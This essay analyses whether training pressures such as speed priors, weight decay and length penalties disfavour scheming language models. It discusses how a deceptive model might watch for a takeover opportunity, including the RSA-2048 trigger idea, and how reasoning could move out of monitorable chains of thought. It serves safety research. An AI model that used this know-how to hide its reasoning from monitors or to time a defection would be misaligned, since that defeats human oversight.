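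Within a single text, the model can easily remember its decision. It can make the decision while processing an early token, and attention heads can carry the result to later ones. In a 32-layer model processing a text of 5,000 tokens, ten steps on one token are at most about 0.003% of all steps. If the decision takes five layers, later tokens can use it from their sixth layer on. Reading the decision takes some attention capacity on each later token, but far less computation than repeating the argument.

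Remembering from one episode to the next is harder. A language model's computation during a forward pass (one run through its layers) does not change its weights. Only gradient updates do, and they store whatever would have lowered the loss. Defenders of the amortization argument answer that this is enough, because the gradient strengthens deceptive reasoning if it improves the output. But the gradient also strengthens any more direct route from the task to the right output, and such a route does not need reasoning about future power.

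Carlsmith describes what might happen if a model did store the conclusion. The conclusion takes up parameters, which reduces the saving from a simpler goal. Once the conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might also keep it and discard the goal that led to it. A model that loses its original goal but still tries to do well in training is no longer a schemer, although it may have other faults. The goal would survive if the model also used it for something that training rewards.

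Weight decay can shrink even a very small rule without shrinking everything else, because it acts on each weight separately. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 million times as much, but if the rule's trigger never appears in training, nothing in the data counteracts the decay. The argument that the rule is too small to remove is stronger if the rule consists almost entirely of knowledge that the model uses for other purposes.

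### Whether the argument fits into one pass

Sceptics also doubt that a model could reach the conclusion within a single pass. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass, because longer numbers require more consecutive steps. Training rewards correct multiplication much more directly than deception. The sceptics argue that if training has not produced a general method for multiplication, we should not expect it to produce a chain of reasoning about seizing power.

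The comparison is weak because the argument for scheming is short. It goes roughly from having a goal to needing power, then to needing to avoid modification, and then to doing well in training. That takes perhaps six steps, and that number does not grow with the input. Models also have to follow this kind of reasoning to predict what a deceptive person in a story will write next. Carlsmith adds that a model may not have to discover the argument, because people have already written about it. When he asked GPT-4 what deceptive alignment was, it explained it correctly.

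### Checking for opportunities

A schemer has to keep checking whether its opportunity has come. For models only somewhat more capable than people, Carlsmith expects this to be harder than deciding to do the task well. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly stage fake opportunities and control much of what the plotters can learn. If a model puts too much effort into checking, it does its task less well, which training penalizes. If it checks too little, it may get caught, and if it waits too long, its overseers have time to improve their defences.

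A model could check some conditions with little computation. Carlsmith discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could wait until it sees the two primes, which overseers cannot fake to test it. Almost no input contains anything that looks like a solution, so the model would rarely need to check one closely. But Carlsmith points out that such an obvious signal may not arrive before the model's own work has helped people close off its opportunities.

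Checks also don't have to run on every token. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens and takes 50 actions could check only before each action, which is 1% of its tokens. If each check occupied the whole network for as long as the original decision did, checking would use an average of 0.03% to 0.16% of a 32-layer model's computation. A difficult check could take much longer.

Traps may add less computation to scheming than one would hope. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger expects that a schemer retrained after falling for a trap would mostly become more cautious, because that is a smaller change than acquiring a new goal. Greater caution may only require a higher threshold for evidence of an opportunity, which takes no additional steps, though it would also make the model miss more real opportunities.

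Sabotage before a takeover would use more of the network's capacity, because the schemer has to invent explanations and keep them consistent. A murderer similarly has to make up an alibi and remember it, while an honest person can just recall where they were. A schemer that only performs well avoids this work, since it can behave just like a model that wants to be rewarded.

Carlsmith also considers whether scheming could hurt a model's performance in a way other than by adding steps. If two people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a payment at the end, the first may do better because all his habits and tastes concern bricks. A model whose machinery deals only with its task might similarly outperform a schemer. But people with purely instrumental motives often do excellent work, and Carlsmith finds the idea speculative and gives it little weight.

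### Double descent and the smallest model that fits

Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, but he doubts that developers can exploit this. He argues that larger models do better because more computation allows them to use simpler algorithms that take longer to run. A developer who wanted to favour speed as much as possible would choose the smallest model that fits the training data, which has the worst test loss on a double descent curve. He infers that simplicity, not speed, helps models do well on real-world data, and that competition will therefore push developers away from a bias towards speed.

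The inference assumes that the model with the fewest parameters that can fit the data also does the least computation. His curve comes from translation models that differ in the size of their internal representation. In the matching experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, all the transformers had six layers, so the narrowest model that fit the data needed no fewer serial steps than the widest. The steps of a schemer's decision have to run in sequence, but these experiments do not test how limiting the number of serial steps affects generalization.

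A network's size and computation per token also don't determine how well it generalizes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model that learned from eight others did much better than a model of the same size trained only on the text. Both perform the same amount of computation per token, so the difference came from the training method. Likewise, a trained network that has been pruned can do much better than a network of the same reduced size trained from scratch. Small networks can compute functions that generalize well, but these functions are hard to find by training.

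Regularization weakens the inference further, because a ridge penalty or early stopping can shrink or remove the peak without changing how much computation the trained model performs. Carlsmith also reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that current models do not fit their training data at all. Their developers are therefore not choosing between models on either side of this peak.

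Hubinger treats double descent as evidence about inductive bias, not as the problem itself, so removing the peak would not by itself change his mind. He predicts that the peak would vanish if models became available in order of simplicity. A ridge penalty can remove the peak, which fits this prediction if small weights count as simple. But this also means that a well-regularized small model can generalize well, which removes the reason to think that speed and good generalization conflict.

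A weaker version of his argument still holds. Developers build larger models because they perform better, and the same extra reasoning takes up a smaller share of a larger model. This applies fully to width and storage, but less to serial steps, because depth grows slowly.

### Weighing speed against simplicity

An argument from 2022 holds that the right balance between speed and simplicity would disfavour deception. It works with a prior, a rule that gives more weight to some programs than to others before any data come in. A simplicity prior favours short programs, and a speed prior favours programs that finish quickly. The argument compares three designs:

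| Design | What it stores | What it computes each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | The trained goal | How to do the task |
| Slow schemer | A simple goal of its own | What training wants, why to comply, and how to do the task |
| Fast schemer | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, and how to do the task |

The fast schemer needs slightly more storage and computation than the honest model, because it stores an additional goal and runs an additional test. The slow schemer stores less than the honest model if its own goal is simple enough, but it has to compute more. With Carlsmith's figures, the slow schemer has the overall advantage only if saving 1% of the parameters is worth more than 1,000 times as much as saving 1% of the computation. On this argument, storing a useful fact normally uses fewer resources than working it out repeatedly, so a reasonably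 strong speed prior would favour honesty.

One objection is that the slow schemer's extra computation would be close to zero, because a capable model can infer what its overseers want almost instantly and needs this ability for its task anyway. But an honest model could use the same ability by storing the short instruction "find out what they want and do it", which it would not have to derive from a distant goal. Hubinger counters that such an instruction is hard to get exactly right, because it must specify whose wishes count and how to interpret them in every situation.

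Critics also question whether a trained network contains a general planner into which training can insert different goals. If its goals consist of many heuristics spread throughout the network, replacing them would take far more than a million parameters, and a schemer would need a whole new set. Another difficulty is that a speed prior may select a program that searches quickly for solutions to a task, and that search could itself be biased toward simple solutions, including deceptive ones.

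### The objection that runtime is fixed

A more basic objection is that neither prior describes deep learning. Speed and simplicity priors compare programs with different running times and lengths, whereas training adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and runtime the developers have already fixed. On this view, researchers should study how real networks generalize instead of reasoning from such priors. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. His critic asked how this would work.

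One possible measure is the number of parameters that have to take particular values. Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count measures this for a trained network. A solution that leaves more parameters free occupies a larger volume of parameter space, which is the analogue of a shorter program. A computation with fewer steps leaves free the parameters that more steps would have used, so faster computations also occupy a larger volume. Carlsmith similarly notes that the extra reasoning that scheming requires may have to be encoded in the weights, which would make a scheming network less simple as well as slower.

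The objection is right that running time alone puts no pressure on a fixed network. A model gains nothing by finishing early, because the remaining layers run anyway. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger likewise describes model size as a hard cap on computation rather than a gradual preference for less of it. A cap discourages extra reasoning only on inputs where the task needs all the available computation. Hubinger suggests that a penalty on the average computation per input might work better, since it would favour the shortest route on every input. Even without such a penalty, extra reasoning can displace useful steps, interfere with other computation, and lose weights to weight decay.

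### Interference between features

When features share dimensions, a model has to separate the features it needs from the rest. Suppose a layer of width m represents features as random directions of length 1. The squared overlap of two such directions averages 1/m. If k other features are active with a strength of 1, the reading of any one feature includes noise with a variance of about k/m. With 100 other features active and a width of 4,096, the noise is typically about 0.16.

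A schemer's reasoning adds active features and therefore noise. Adding one active feature to 100 raises the noise variance by 1%, as much as making the layer 1% narrower would. In the model by Liu and colleagues, loss is inversely proportional to width. If all of an 8-billion-parameter model's 0.18 nats of loss due to limited size came from this kind of noise, one extra feature active in every layer would add about 0.0018 nats, and one active in a tenth of the layers would add about 0.00018 nats. Both figures are rough upper estimates, because training can arrange features better than at random.

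A layer that computes with its features can filter out much of this noise. Take a unit that should switch on only when features a and b are both active:

ReLU(2(a + b) − 3)

The output is 1 if features a and b are both active and 0 if only one is. When only one is active, noise causes a false signal if it raises the sum a + b by more than ½. The noise in the sum has a variance of 2k/m, where k is the number of other active features and m is the width. If we treat the noise as normally distributed, the chance of a false signal is one in 5 million with 20 other active features and a width of 4,096. With 25 other active features, the chance rises to about one in 330,000. Doubling the width then reduces it to one in 13 billion.

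Interference can therefore be harmful in a crowded layer and negligible in one only twice as wide. This supports the spare-room argument, since additional width can absorb the noise even if the network has no additional steps. Evidence for strong superposition suggests that real models are crowded, but crowding differs between layers and inputs.

The amount of interference also depends on the kind of feature. If the decision "do well in training" is always active, it produces the same disturbance on every input. This disturbance won't affect later layers if their weights are at right angles to its direction, which uses one dimension out of 4,096. Checks for opportunities vary with the input, so later layers cannot remove their effects this way. However, the checks would add little interference if they relied on features that the model computes anyway, such as whether a user's story is plausible.

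### What weight decay charges for extra machinery

The cost from weight decay does not depend on how large the rest of the network is. In AdamW, the decay pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, while Adam pushes it by the average recent gradient divided by the gradient's typical size. The two balance when

average gradient / typical gradient = λw

For a weight of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.002. To preserve the weight, the data have to push against the decay with an average strength of 0.2% of the typical gradient.

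This threshold is low enough that machinery can survive by helping only a little on the task, but it must help somewhat, whatever the network's size. A schemer's general planning ability easily meets the threshold because the task requires it. The connections that link this ability to a distant goal meet it only if the network's output would be worse without them. If a direct link to the task would work just as well, training gives these connections no lasting support once that link exists. Until then, the goal may be the model's only reason to perform well, in which case the gradient would maintain it.

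Much stronger weight decay would raise the threshold. At 3.2, the setting Kim and colleagues found best for their largest models, the threshold would be 6.4% for a weight of the same size. But stronger decay would also shrink the weights, which lowers the threshold, so the net effect on the parts of the network that carry out scheming is hard to predict. Developers with plenty of new text have little reason to use such strong decay.

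### Writing the reasoning down

Reasoning models can get more serial steps by writing. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the most advanced models cannot solve a complex problem in one go, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers. A model can then carry out ten steps of reasoning about training, but the steps take up tokens and an overseer can read them.

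If a schemer wrote its argument down in 30 tokens, that would be 8% of the average of 386 tokens one reasoning model used for a grade-school maths problem, but only 0.3% of a 10,000-token solution. When training rewards only the final answer, the extra tokens don't lower the reward unless they make the answer less accurate or push the output past a length limit.

A length penalty changes this by reducing the reward for every token. If training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, the penalty makes shorter correct attempts score higher than longer ones. How quickly training can detect a superfluous 30-token argument depends on how much the lengths vary for other reasons. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 90 attempts with the argument and 90 without it. With a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens,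 it takes about 36,000 of each. Lengths vary more on long tasks, so slack is much greater there.

Hubinger says chain-of-thought prompting could favour speed on average if the model writes the shortest chain that solves each problem. Carlsmith similarly proposes putting models under time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read. He warns that such measures may make models less competitive, and that some come close to using less capable models.

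A length penalty also favors moving reasoning out of the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines models whose written reasoning became less informative to overseers because training compressed it, and presents a training method that restores much of the lost information. If a schemer's argument fits into a few layers, a penalty on written tokens may hide the argument without removing it. The argument would then use the share of serial steps calculated above.

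Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often follow invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. It also cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who derive a limit on how much serial computation a transformer can do without writing it down. A scheming model is thus least able to hide its reasoning when both its task and its plotting need many consecutive steps.

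### Reasoning without writing

That freedom is growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), studied how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they can control the contents of a written one. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are harder to monitor,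 and argues that all leading developers should publish this relationship for their own models.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites findings that GPT-6 Astra does well on problems that require combining several facts, and that it can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought. Such a model could probably carry out six steps of reasoning about training. Since OpenAI's models are less than twice as deep as GPT-4, the improvement must come largely from doing more within each layer or from needing fewer steps for the same inference. Either change would also mean that a schemer's reasoning needs fewer layers.

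Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping adds serial steps without adding parameters. If a 32-layer model ran all its layers twice, a ten-step decision would take up 1.6% to 7.8% of the model's serial steps instead of 3.1% to 15.6%. The extra passes still take time and money, so developers have a reason to run only as many as the task needs.

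It is uncertain whether looping explains why Astra writes less. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka attributes the shorter reasoning to ability, since stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that in the earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody considers Sol harder to interpret for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause. If he is right, reasoning without writing the steps down will continue to get easier even for models that do not loop.
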